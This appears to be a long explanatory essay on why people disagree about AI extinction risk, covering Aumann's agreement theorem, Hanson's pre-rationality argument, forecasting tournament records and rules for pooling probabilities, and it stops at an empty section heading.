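People arguing about AI often lack common knowledge of each other's credences. Their published figures cover different outcomes and dates, and they may suspect one another of exaggerating. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Because they were wrong about those forecasts, they couldn't have had common knowledge of them.

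This can't explain much of the gap between Ann and Ben, who have spent a month explaining themselves to each other. Later researchers, whose work Cowen and Hanson review, found that similar results hold under weaker assumptions. The two people don't have to be perfect Bayesians, or be certain that the other is honest or that they heard correctly. If each sees only a small chance of dishonesty or mishearing, their credences can differ only slightly.

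Ann and Ben may also be unsure how much evidence the other's number is based on. In another of Aumann's examples, two people each toss the same coin of unknown bias four times. One gets three heads and the other gets one, so their credences in heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. A single toss each could have produced the same credences. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own number, and they may still disagree after exchanging numbers once. The theorem implies that they would agree if they kept exchanging numbers, but people arguing about AI seldom do so more than once or twice.

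The most serious failure is probably that people don't update as the theorem requires. Karger and colleagues say it would be puzzling that the tournament participants didn't persuade one another if they were careful Bayesians, but less puzzling if they were people of limited rationality looking to confirm their views.

In the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson describes a symptom anyone can check for, which he calls foreseeing to disagree. Suppose Ann tells Ben that she expects his next estimate to be too low. If they were Bayesians with a common prior, he would account for her warning, and she could no longer expect his estimate to be too low. In reality, she can predict with great confidence that it will be far below hers. Either one of them is ignoring information or their priors differ, and only differing priors would leave both blameless.

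### Are such disagreements honest?

Some theorists hold that no prior is more rational than any other. As Cowen and Hanson point out, evidence hardly ever settles a question completely, so if every prior is acceptable, almost every belief is too. Ann could then keep her 90%, but she couldn't call Ben's 0.1%, or anyone else's number, unreasonable.

The economist John Harsanyi held that rational people with the same information would never disagree. Aumann noted that his own theorem might count as evidence against this, because people who respect each other do disagree. He didn't think this evidence was conclusive, since they might suspect each other of systematic biases.

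Cowen and Hanson ask whether people meet the standards they apply to others, without trying to settle which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people fail to meet those standards. Someone can be dishonest in this sense while believing everything they say.

The argument begins with people's high opinion of themselves. In one survey, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. Suppose John believes, without evidence, that he reasons better than Mary, and Mary believes the reverse. Their first impressions of any subject depend partly on chance, such as their mood or how they first heard about it. If both trust their own impressions more, they will keep finding things to disagree about. Yet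 people readily criticise this bias in others, for example in a school administrator who favours his own son for an award.

Cowen and Hanson also make a rough calculation, which supposes that one in 10,000 people really avoids the fault and that two billion people have each had a hundred conversations long enough for two such people to recognise each other. About a thousand pairs should then no longer have disagreements of this kind. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart perhaps from cult-like or fan-like relationships. They conclude that few people, themselves included, have good grounds for thinking they are an exception.

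They present this only as a tentative conclusion, and the surveys don't show that vanity causes any particular disagreement. Ann might think Ben is as clever as she is and still trust long arguments more than he does. But she can apply their standard to herself. If someone told her that the Earth was flat and defended the claim by citing a different prior, she would ask for evidence, so it would be odd for her to expect Ben to accept the same excuse from her.

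### Hanson's argument from origins

Some priors seem irrational to keep because of where they came from. In an example from *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, you learn that a few minutes ago someone put a probe into your brain and changed your prior at random. You would probably want to change it back.

In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) turns this intuition into an argument about everyone's priors. Standard models of rational belief treat each person's prior as fixed and known to all, so nobody in them can ask how likely they were to have received a different one.

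Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which a person doesn't yet know which priors they and other people will receive. The person's credences at this stage are their **pre-prior**. They cover both what the world is like and who will get which prior. The person then learns who got which, and Hanson requires the result to match the prior they actually have:

pre-prior credence in an event, given who received which prior = credence in that event under one's own prior

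He calls this the **pre-rationality condition**. It has a surprising consequence for two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose one has a prior of 80% that it is infinite, and the other has a prior of 30%.

1. Given that she received 80% and he received 30%, her pre-prior must put the chance of an infinite universe at 80%.
2. The condition also covers the case in which nature swapped their priors. Given that she received 30% and he received 80%, her pre-prior must put the chance at 30%.
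3. Suppose she thinks the swap was equally likely whatever the size of the universe. Then learning which way round the priors went tells her nothing about the universe, and the two figures should be equal.
4. They aren't equal, so she must give up either the assumption in step 3 or her different prior.

To keep her 80%, she has to believe that she was more likely to receive that prior if the universe is infinite than if it is not. The condition also implies that, once she knows her own prior, she learns nothing more about the universe from his. So she must think that her prior is correlated with the truth, and that his is correlated with the truth only through its correlation with hers. If he keeps his 30%, he must believe the reverse.

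Ordinary science gives a brother and sister who disagree little reason to favor their own prior over the other's. If genes influence optimism, both siblings inherit theirs through the same random process, and neither is more likely to inherit optimism when things are going to turn out well. Hanson thinks the same problem arises if children pick up their priors by copying adults.

The argument doesn't apply to differences that come from information. A modern doctor who would have believed in the four humours if born in 1300 needn't compromise with that imaginary self, because the modern doctor has seen evidence that the medieval one lacked.

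### The careless programmer

Suppose a programmer sets an AI's general level of optimism by hitting number keys without looking. The AI corrects itself wherever it can check the results, but the setting still affects its estimates about anything untested. It gives an untested project a 2/3 chance of success, but would have given it 1/3 with the other likely setting. The AI then finds out how the programmer chose the setting.

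The AI isn't pre-rational, because the keys the programmer hit had nothing to do with which projects succeed. On Hanson's view, it shouldn't just keep its probability at 2/3.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to this with a similar example. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will assign a 60% or a 40% chance of heads to a later, unrelated toss. In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski accepts that the robot breaks no law of probability by keeping its prior. Likewise, the careless programmer's AI can consistently believe that two-thirds of projects succeed and that the other setting would have made it wrong. Hanson's condition therefore goes beyond the laws of probability, and the AI needs some reason to accept it.

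Dai also complained that Hanson doesn't explain what an agent should do if it finds that it isn't pre-rational. In a comment on Demski's post, Hanson replied that a complete method for becoming rational is too much to ask for at once, and that he was only proposing one more constraint. Demski thinks this is fair for a new idea. He compares Hanson's condition to Nash equilibrium, in which no player of a game can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash didn't have to explain how players would reach one when he first proposed the idea. But if nobody could ever explain how an agent becomes pre-rational, Demski would count that against Hanson's condition.

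It is also unclear whether an agent can coherently hold beliefs about its own prior. An agent that is certain which prior it has gives every alternative a probability of zero, so conditioning on having a different prior requires dividing by zero. Hanson introduced pre-priors to get around this. Demski objects that the agent never had a pre-prior, so it is hard to see why it should follow a rule about imaginary beliefs. One could instead treat the pre-prior as the agent's real beliefs about what would have happened in other circumstances, but he suspects this creates new difficulties.

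Even so, Demski shares Hanson's feeling that something is wrong with an agent that knows its prior is arbitrary and keeps using it anyway. He imagines cosmic rays sometimes altering a robot's beliefs. Its designers could build it to repair itself when it finds evidence that a ray has hit a particular memory cell. This is clearly sensible and seems to require only ordinary beliefs about what damaged what. People do something similar when they distrust a gloomy thought because they haven't slept.

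The robot can restore an earlier belief, but an AI whose setting was random from the start has none. It could move to 1/2, the average of the two settings. One reader of Demski's post objected that averaging worthless predictions produces another worthless prediction. The reply was that averaging removes random variation, though it leaves any error that all the predictions share. The arithmetic supports the reply. Whatever the true success rate, always saying 1/2 has an expected squared error 1/36 lower than saying 2/3 or 1/3 at random. If the true rate is 2/3, an AI already set to 2/3 would do better to stay there, but it has no way of knowing that.

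Dai objects that the same reasoning would require people to treat their values as accidents too, and so to end up with the same values as everyone else, which seems absurd. Hanson denies that the reasoning extends to values. Demski also finds it more reasonable to average beliefs than values, but he admits that the line between them is blurry. Another objection, which Demski attributes to Yudkowsky, is that every justification ends somewhere, so finding bias in the process that created a prior doesn't automatically mean giving up the prior. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to justify all their beliefs at once, but it helps Ann less because she can examine one questionable belief using all her others.

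### Two starting points about AI

In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the observation that more capable species have often driven less capable ones to extinction. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues write that they don't know why the groups started with different priors. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will wipe out a species that has lasted hundreds of thousands of years or that humans will survive alongside something smarter than themselves.

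Suppose Ben starts from an expectation of slow change and Ann starts from the fate of other species. Neither starting point is a prior in Aumann's sense, because nobody is born with either view. Cowen and Hanson observe that people can form detailed opinions on far more topics than their DNA could encode. The philosopher Patrick Suppes complains in *Where do Bayesian priors come from?* (2007) that there is almost no detailed discussion of how past experience forms priors. When people say that they have different priors about AI, they probably mean that they drew different conclusions from experience and can no longer trace how. That is a difference in information or in reasoning, and neither is an exception to Aumann's theorem.

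Ann and Ben both know that most years bring little change and that the mammoths died out. They differ in how much weight they give each fact when thinking about AI. If they have reasons for their weights, they can state and debate those reasons. Otherwise the weights may come from temperament, training or friends. Rosenberg and colleagues found hints of this. The sceptics seemed more conscientious, and some early reviewers guessed that the worried group was more open to new experiences. Each group also expected to learn more if its own kind of experts changed their minds than if the other side's did.

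Ben's and Ann's starting points are both well founded, but neither shows how relevant it is to AI. Ben has good reason to believe that change is slow in ordinary years, since he would have noticed if most of them had brought upheaval. But his experience would have been the same whether or not machines that surpass people at everything will be an exception. Similarly, Ann would have read a different history if large animals had thrived wherever humans arrived, but that history would be the same whether or not AI will behave like a rival species.

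Suppose Ann got her weights from a few persuasive writers she read as a student, and from friends who had read them too. To keep those weights merely because they are hers, she must believe that these influences were more likely to lead her to them if AI really is like a rival species than if it isn't. She has some reason to believe this, because sound arguments probably persuade people more often than unsound ones. But Ben can say the same about whatever persuaded him, so she also has to explain why his influences were less reliable than hers.

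Suppose Ben got his weights from years of forecasting questions on which "little will change" was usually the right answer. To rely on those weights, he must believe that those years would have left him more worried if an AI catastrophe were coming by 2100. If the questions all closed within months, it is hard to see how they could have.

If neither Ann nor Ben can defend the origin of their weights, both have a reason to move towards a common starting point, though this wouldn't end the disagreement. Suppose that before considering any detailed argument about AI, Ann started at 50% and Ben at 1%. Ann is now at 90%, so the arguments must have multiplied her odds by 9. Ben is now at 0.1%, so they must have divided his by about 10. If both started again from 10% and read the arguments as before, Ann would end at 50% and Ben at about 1.1%. Their odds would still differ by a factor of about 90,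 entirely because they read the same arguments differently.

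## Using forecasting records to set the weights

Ben discounts the AI specialists partly because the generalist forecasters he relies on have a measured record of accuracy, and a neutral person would take that reason seriously. Ann could likewise cite the specialists' forecasts of AI progress. To judge either claim, we need to know how good the records are and how much more weight a better record should get.

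### From forecasts to weights

Likelihood ratios work for comparing forecasters just as they did for Maria's clues about her flatmate. Suppose Rosa and Sam, two reporters on a local newspaper, answer the same three questions in January, and their editor trusts them equally.

| Forecast | Rosa | Sam | What happened | Ratio, Rosa to Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge reopens by June | 80% | 50% | It reopened | 80/50 = 1.6 |
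| The mayor resigns this year | 30% | 10% | The mayor stayed | 70/90 = 0.78 |
| The tram line opens on time | 10% | 40% | It opened late | 90/60 = 1.5 |

Each ratio is the probability Rosa gave to what happened, divided by the probability Sam gave it. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 1.9, so the editor should now give Rosa about 65% of the weight and Sam 35%.

As with Maria's clues, the questions have to be independent. If the council took money from the tram line to finish the bridge, Rosa might have got both questions right just by knowing about that decision. The method also penalises confident mistakes heavily. If Sam had given the bridge a 1% chance of reopening, that question alone would have favoured Rosa by 80 to 1.

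### The tournament of 2022

The best-known attempt to collect such a record for AI risk is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants discussed the questions in teams, revised their forecasts and wrote out their reasons. The institute rewarded both accuracy and good reasons.

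Nobody could check the forecasts for 2050 or 2100 against outcomes, so the institute used reciprocal scoring instead. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored higher.

These were the median forecasts for 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
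| AI causes extinction, or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released, so these numbers are a poor guide to what they think now.

The first row is the event Ann and Ben are arguing about, without the condition that AI advances rapidly by 2030. The superforecasters' 2.13% therefore includes futures in which AI progress stalls, and it is still 21 times Ben's 0.1%. Ben would have to give up his estimate even if he could show that superforecasters deserve all the weight.

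He might prefer the participants with the best reciprocal scores, who tended to see less danger. The top fifth of AI experts by this score gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%. But that group was only five people, and their high scores showed that they knew what others thought, not what AI will do. The superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

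### Thirty-eight answers

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and these experts did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

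Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The first did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This should worry Ben, because in most periods a forecaster could build up a good record by always predicting little change.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

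| | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

If a reader had trusted the two groups equally before the olympiad result, a ratio of 3.7 would raise the experts' share of the weight to 79%. The weighted average of the two groups' median forecasts for extinction would then rise from 1.7% to about 2.4%, a modest change given how badly the olympiad forecasts missed.

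Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65, but this probably greatly overstates the evidence because the four questions are far from independent. Anyone who realised in 2022 that language models were about to improve quickly would have done well on all of them. The overstatement hardly matters for the extinction estimate, since even a ratio of 65 would raise the average only to just under the experts' own figure of 3%. Showing that the experts were the better forecasters therefore doesn't help Ann justify a figure of 90%.

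The likelihood ratio of 3.7 compares two groups that both thought the event very unlikely, and how large the experts' lead seems depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score, a common alternative, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome. By that measure, the experts' advantage on the olympiad question is about the same as the advantage of someone who gave 80% to an event that happened over someone who gave it 60%, a case where the likelihood ratio is only 1.3. A group can therefore do much worse on a few long shots and still match the other group's average Brier score over many questions.

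A less flattering explanation for the AI experts' success is that people who work on a technology tend to expect it to advance quickly. In climate technology, this tendency made the experts' forecasts worse. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air. The superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. If enthusiasm for one's own field explains both results, the AI experts were partly lucky that their field advanced quickly.

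The institute also checked whether participants' short-term accuracy was related to their views about the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This doesn't prove that short-term skill is irrelevant, because with 38 questions and scores so close together, the test could easily have missed a weak relationship. But it is the largest test so far, and it provides no evidence that good forecasters are either more or less worried about these risks.

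### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel, LEAP, for regular forecasts, and a few of these can already be compared with results. One forecast uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of work by a human expert, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey that opened on 20 April, the best model stood at 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

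A median forecast should be too low half the time, so a result above it doesn't discredit the forecaster. Making most of the expected progress in under three weeks is stronger evidence that the forecast was too low, although the measurement is becoming less reliable. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR has relatively few tasks left that the latest models can't do.

People who simply extended the trend have also underestimated progress. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers predicted that models would reach 30-minute tasks by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can probably already do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes.

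A second panel forecast depends heavily on its wording. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report a median expert probability of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven problems, only one of which had been solved at the time. For 2030, the median probabilities were 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters.

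It took about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the company's AI agents had shown that the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was found with the company's model Claude. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct the next day.

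Yet the panel's question isn't settled. A solution counts only after credible reports from the Clay institute that it was found by AI, or by people who testify that AI helped them substantially. For human-led work, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. If no such reports appear by the deadline, the answer is "No".

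Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the problem in advance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he points out that the Clay institute requires publication, at least a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a problem solved. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For the 40%, he relied heavily on an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away.

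Under the panel's wording, a report that a solution exists is enough, even if the prize hasn't been awarded, so an answer could come sooner than Mayland assumed. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) doesn't provide one yet. It calls the announcement of the Riemann proof historic, but maintains that a solution needs broad acceptance based on understanding, and defends taking time to assess the proof.

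If the question resolves "Yes" by 2030, Mayland gains weight relative to the median superforecaster, having given that outcome about twice the probability (40% against 20.5%). If it resolves "No", Mayland loses weight, having given that outcome 60% against the superforecaster's 79.5%. But the question could resolve "No" because the mathematicians were slow, and Mayland would still lose weight to people who thought AI less likely to succeed. Anyone who uses such records to choose whom to trust about AI should therefore check what each question measured.

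Experts and superforecasters had almost identical medians on both forecasts, so neither forecast separates the two groups. Their 2022 forecasts about AI were much further apart, and the superforecasters have changed their views more since then. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose by 0.39, against 0.20 for the experts, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. If we calculate a ratio from the 2022 forecasts, we penalise superforecasters for views that many of them no longer hold.

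### The records of individuals

Group medians hide differences in skill between forecasters, and arguments about AI often depend on whether to trust a particular person. Yudkowsky is the obvious case, since he has been among the most influential pessimists for over two decades. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that people were giving Yudkowsky's pessimism too much weight and that his record of dramatic predictions was mixed at best.

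Garfinkel's examples start in 1999, when Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause extinction. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he was confident that progress would come in a sudden local leap and wouldn't need enormous computing power. In the following years, several competing companies spent huge sums on computing and steadily improved their models.

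Some people replied that Garfinkel had picked out failures, and that it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by opinions from his early twenties that he had since disowned. They also thought Garfinkel gave him too little credit for taking advanced AI seriously long before most researchers did. The objection about selection is a good one, because a list of someone's worst predictions is weak evidence of how good their predictions are on average. The objection about age is only partly right. The early errors are weak evidence of how well Yudkowsky reasons now, but they do show that he could once be very sure of an imminent technological catastrophe and be wrong.

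Few of these predictions came with numbers, and even fewer can be compared with a rival's probability for the same event. One exception comes from *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), in which Paul Christiano reports that he put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. An AI did win gold, which favours Yudkowsky by a factor of at least 2, the ratio of their probabilities. Had there been no gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1. The result also favours Yudkowsky over the superforecasters, who gave a probability of 2.3%, by a factor of about 7. This is only one question, but both Garfinkel's critics and his supporters can check it, and it deserves at least as much attention as an unquantified remark from 1999.

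Sceptics have made failed predictions too. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, however large the model became. Chatbots were soon answering such questions correctly. A year later the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all his settled public bets, bet that no AI would earn As on five out of six of his exams before 2029. Within about three months a new model had earned an A on one, and Caplan admitted that he had badly misjudged the technology.

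Caplan's case is a reason to be wary of relying on a general forecasting record. He had a winning streak, mostly on economics and politics, but it was no guide to how badly he would do on AI.

These examples have the same defect as Garfinkel's, because opponents picked them. A fairer collection would include the dated predictions that the roboticist Rodney Brooks published in 2018 and has scored publicly every year since. His doubts that self-driving cars would soon be widespread proved much more accurate than the promises of the companies building them. To compare Yudkowsky with LeCun properly, someone would have to gather all their predictions, decide how to score each one without knowing who made it, and find rival forecasts for each. No such comparison exists, so neither Ann nor Ben can claim that the leading figures on their side have the better record.

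### Outside indicators, and Szilard

In *Contrarian Excuses*, which he wrote on Overcoming Bias after an argument with Yudkowsky, Hanson asks contrarians for signs that outsiders can check. A good forecasting record is the kind of evidence he has in mind. He adds that neutral outsiders start with low credence in the contrarian view, but that it may still be high enough to justify looking further.

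Hanson offers no data for his claim that contrarian views are less accurate on average, but simple arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a question has one standard answer and nine contrarian ones, and at most one of the ten can be right. Even if the standard answer is right only 40% of the time, that leaves 60% for the nine contrarian answers, or less than 7% each on average. The argument is weaker when the standard view has only one real alternative.

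Most of the post describes the excuses contrarians use to avoid this starting point. Some point out that Galileo was right. Others accuse the experts of bias, although contrarians have at least as many biases. Others claim victory because their critics haven't bothered to answer everything they have written, or count only the opinions of people who have read it all. If critics do read it all, contrarians can write more, or complain that those critics had the wrong training. Ann is tempted to discount critics in this way when she says that nobody who has really faced the argument could stay at 10%.

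A commenter on the post told Hanson's opponents that computer scientists mostly rejected their arguments, but the median AI researcher now gives extinction or something similarly bad a 10% chance. Outsiders can see that people with no prior attachment to the warnings have come to accept them. This is a reason to take the danger seriously, but it gives much less support to Ann's 90%, which those same researchers still reject.

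Leo Szilard, whose story Richard Rhodes tells in *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), is a better example than Galileo for anyone worried about technology. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to London, read about it and soon thought of a way to do it. If an element released two neutrons whenever one struck it, the reaction would keep multiplying. He applied for a patent in 1934 and tried to keep the idea secret because he saw that it might lead to a bomb.

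An outsider in 1934 would have counted in Szilard's favour that he was a trained physicist and that his mechanism was definite enough to test. But he had little experience of nuclear research, the people with the most experience disagreed with him, and he couldn't name an element that would work. He tried beryllium and later indium, and both were wrong. By December 1938 he had lost hope and told the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that there was no point in keeping it secret. Within weeks he heard that chemists in Berlin had split uranium. An outsider who gave him a 5% chance in 1934 and thought the idea deserved a laboratory would have been following Hanson's advice.

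The better indicators came in March 1939, when Szilard and others measured the neutrons that uranium releases, in an experiment any well-equipped laboratory could repeat. Earlier that year, Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, had called it a remote possibility that splitting uranium would release neutrons and so perhaps allow a chain reaction. By "remote" he meant about 10%. His colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard's precautions made sense at Fermi's 10%, so he didn't need to be 90% confident to justify them, and neither does Ann to justify hers.

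Stories like this can't show how often contrarians are right. Suppose that over a century 1,000 scientists each defend a view their field rejects, and 20 turn out to be right. Historians write about all 20, and also about 20 of the other 980 whose mistakes were entertaining. Readers will conclude that half of such scientists are right, when only 2% are. Ben could instead underestimate the rate by reading only about failed prophets of doom. To find the real rate, someone would have to list rejected claims from old journals and letters before checking which were right, and then decide which ones resemble a forecast about AI.

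### From capabilities to catastrophe

Almost all forecasting results so far concern what AI can do. Accuracy about that might carry over to predicting catastrophe, since someone who understands why models improve may also understand how they could go wrong, and good forecasters have learned not to be too sure. But whether powerful AI kills a large part of humanity also depends on its goals, whether developers can correct it and how governments respond, and forecasting test scores gives no practice at predicting those. Ray Kurzweil, for example, predicted in 1999 that computers would match human intelligence by 2029, which now looks far better than most forecasts of the time, and he has been an optimist throughout.

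Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback about accuracy comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

Most of the disagreement between the tournament's superforecasters and AI experts seems to have been about what happens after AGI arrives, rather than how fast AI will progress. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI, defined here as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as much, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters', and under this assumption it was still six times as high. This is only a rough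 check, because the wording of the questions differed slightly and only about two dozen AI experts replied.

Ann and Ben have already made that kind of assumption, because their claim applies only if AI advances rapidly by 2030. If the events of 2026 show that Ann's friends were better than Ben's at predicting AI progress, Ben should think rapid advances by 2030 are more likely. But his 0.1% is an estimate of what happens after those advances, and neither side has a record of forecasting that.

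## Combining the opinions of people who disagree

Forecasting records are too weak to justify excluding anyone's opinion, so Ann and Ben each have three probabilities to consider: Ann's 90%, Ben's 0.1% and the expert panel's 10%. **Opinion pooling** means combining several people's probabilities into one with a formula. With equal weights, common formulas give results ranging from 9% to 33% for these three.

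### Three pooling rules

All three rules below can give some people more weight than others, for instance because of their forecasting records. The weights, written w, add up to 1.

The **arithmetic mean** is the same weighted average that combined the reference classes, applied to people's probabilities p:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The **geometric mean of odds** raises each person's odds o to the power of their weight and multiplies the results:

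pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

With equal weights, the **geometric mean of odds** is found by multiplying all n odds together and taking the nth root. The **median** is the middle probability when the probabilities are listed in order. With unequal weights, it is the probability with half the total weight on each side.

| Rule | Calculation with equal weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.1% + 10% + 90%) ÷ 3 | 33% |
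| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of (1/999 × 1/9 × 9), or about 1/10 | 9% |
| Median | middle of 0.1%, 10% and 90% | 10% |

The geometric rule uses odds because taking the geometric mean of probabilities can give inconsistent answers. In an example from *Aggregating forecasts*, Alice gives an 80% chance of rain and Bob gives 99%. The geometric mean of their probabilities is 89% for rain and 4.5% for no rain, which don't add up to 100%. Their odds are 4 to 1 and 99 to 1, which have a geometric mean of about 20 to 1, or a 95% chance of rain.

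Suppose Ben lowers his estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million. The arithmetic mean is still 33%, but the geometric mean falls from 9% to 1%. The median stays at 10%, as it would for any estimate of Ben's below 10%. If the three opinions had been 8%, 10% and 12%, all three rules would have given about 10%. The choice of rule matters most when opinions span several orders of magnitude, as they do for AI.

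### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean makes most sense if one of the people has the right number and we don't know which. Suppose two friends disagree about the species of a wild mushroom. If one is right, it has a 50% chance of being poisonous, and if the other is right, the chance is one in a million. Someone who trusts them equally should put the chance at 25% and not eat the mushroom. The geometric mean of odds gives only 0.1%, which is low enough that someone might eat it. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for a similar case, in which one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and the listener has no idea whom to trust.

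Neyman (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* that the logarithm of the odds measures the strength of evidence, so the geometric mean gives the credence of someone whose evidence had the average strength. In his example, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and divides nearly all the probability equally between the other two. Another expert does the same after looking under the second bed. The monster is almost certainly under the third bed, but the arithmetic mean gives that only a 50% probability. The geometric mean gives it 95%, because it gives more weight to each expert's near-certainty that a bed is safe.

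The median suits cases where extreme answers are often mistakes. A survey respondent may misread the question or type an extra zero, and the median limits the effect of such errors. But it would also limit the effect of a 0.001% answer from a respondent who had an excellent reason for it.

Dietrich and List (2014) argue in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that taking the arithmetic mean of people's probabilities is defensible as a fair way to represent a group, but not as the best use of its members' evidence. Neyman reports that geometric pooling has typically been more accurate on real forecasts, though this evidence covers only questions whose answers researchers could check.

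For Ann and Ben, the weights matter as much as the rule for combining the estimates. Treating the 33% as a mixture of rival answers gives Ann's number a one-third chance of being right, which is generous for one person's estimate against a whole panel's. If she and Ben each get 5% of the weight and the panel gets 90%, the arithmetic mean is 13.5%, the geometric mean is 9.9% and the median is 10%.

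### Updating on shared evidence

Suppose an AI system does something alarming. Ann, Ben and the panel all agree that this was four times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. We could pool their opinions and then multiply the pooled odds by 4, or let each of them update and then pool the new opinions. The order shouldn't matter, but for one of the rules it does:

| Rule | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
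|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 67% | 43% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 29% | 29% |
| Median | 31% | 31% |

Statisticians call a rule **externally Bayesian** if it passes this test. The geometric rule always passes when the weights add up to 1. The median passes on yes-or-no questions but can fail on questions with three or more possible answers. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that, within a broad class of rules, only the geometric one passes in general.

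A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the weights should have changed too. Suppose the alarming event had an 80% chance of happening if the catastrophe is coming and 20% otherwise. Ann, who expects the catastrophe, would have given the event a 74% chance, the panel 26% and Ben 20%. She predicted it best, so her weight should rise from 33% to 62%. Updating each forecast and then averaging with the new weights also gives 67%. The arithmetic mean is consistent as long as we revise the weights whenever evidence arrives, but people who average survey answers seldom do that.

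### Extremizing

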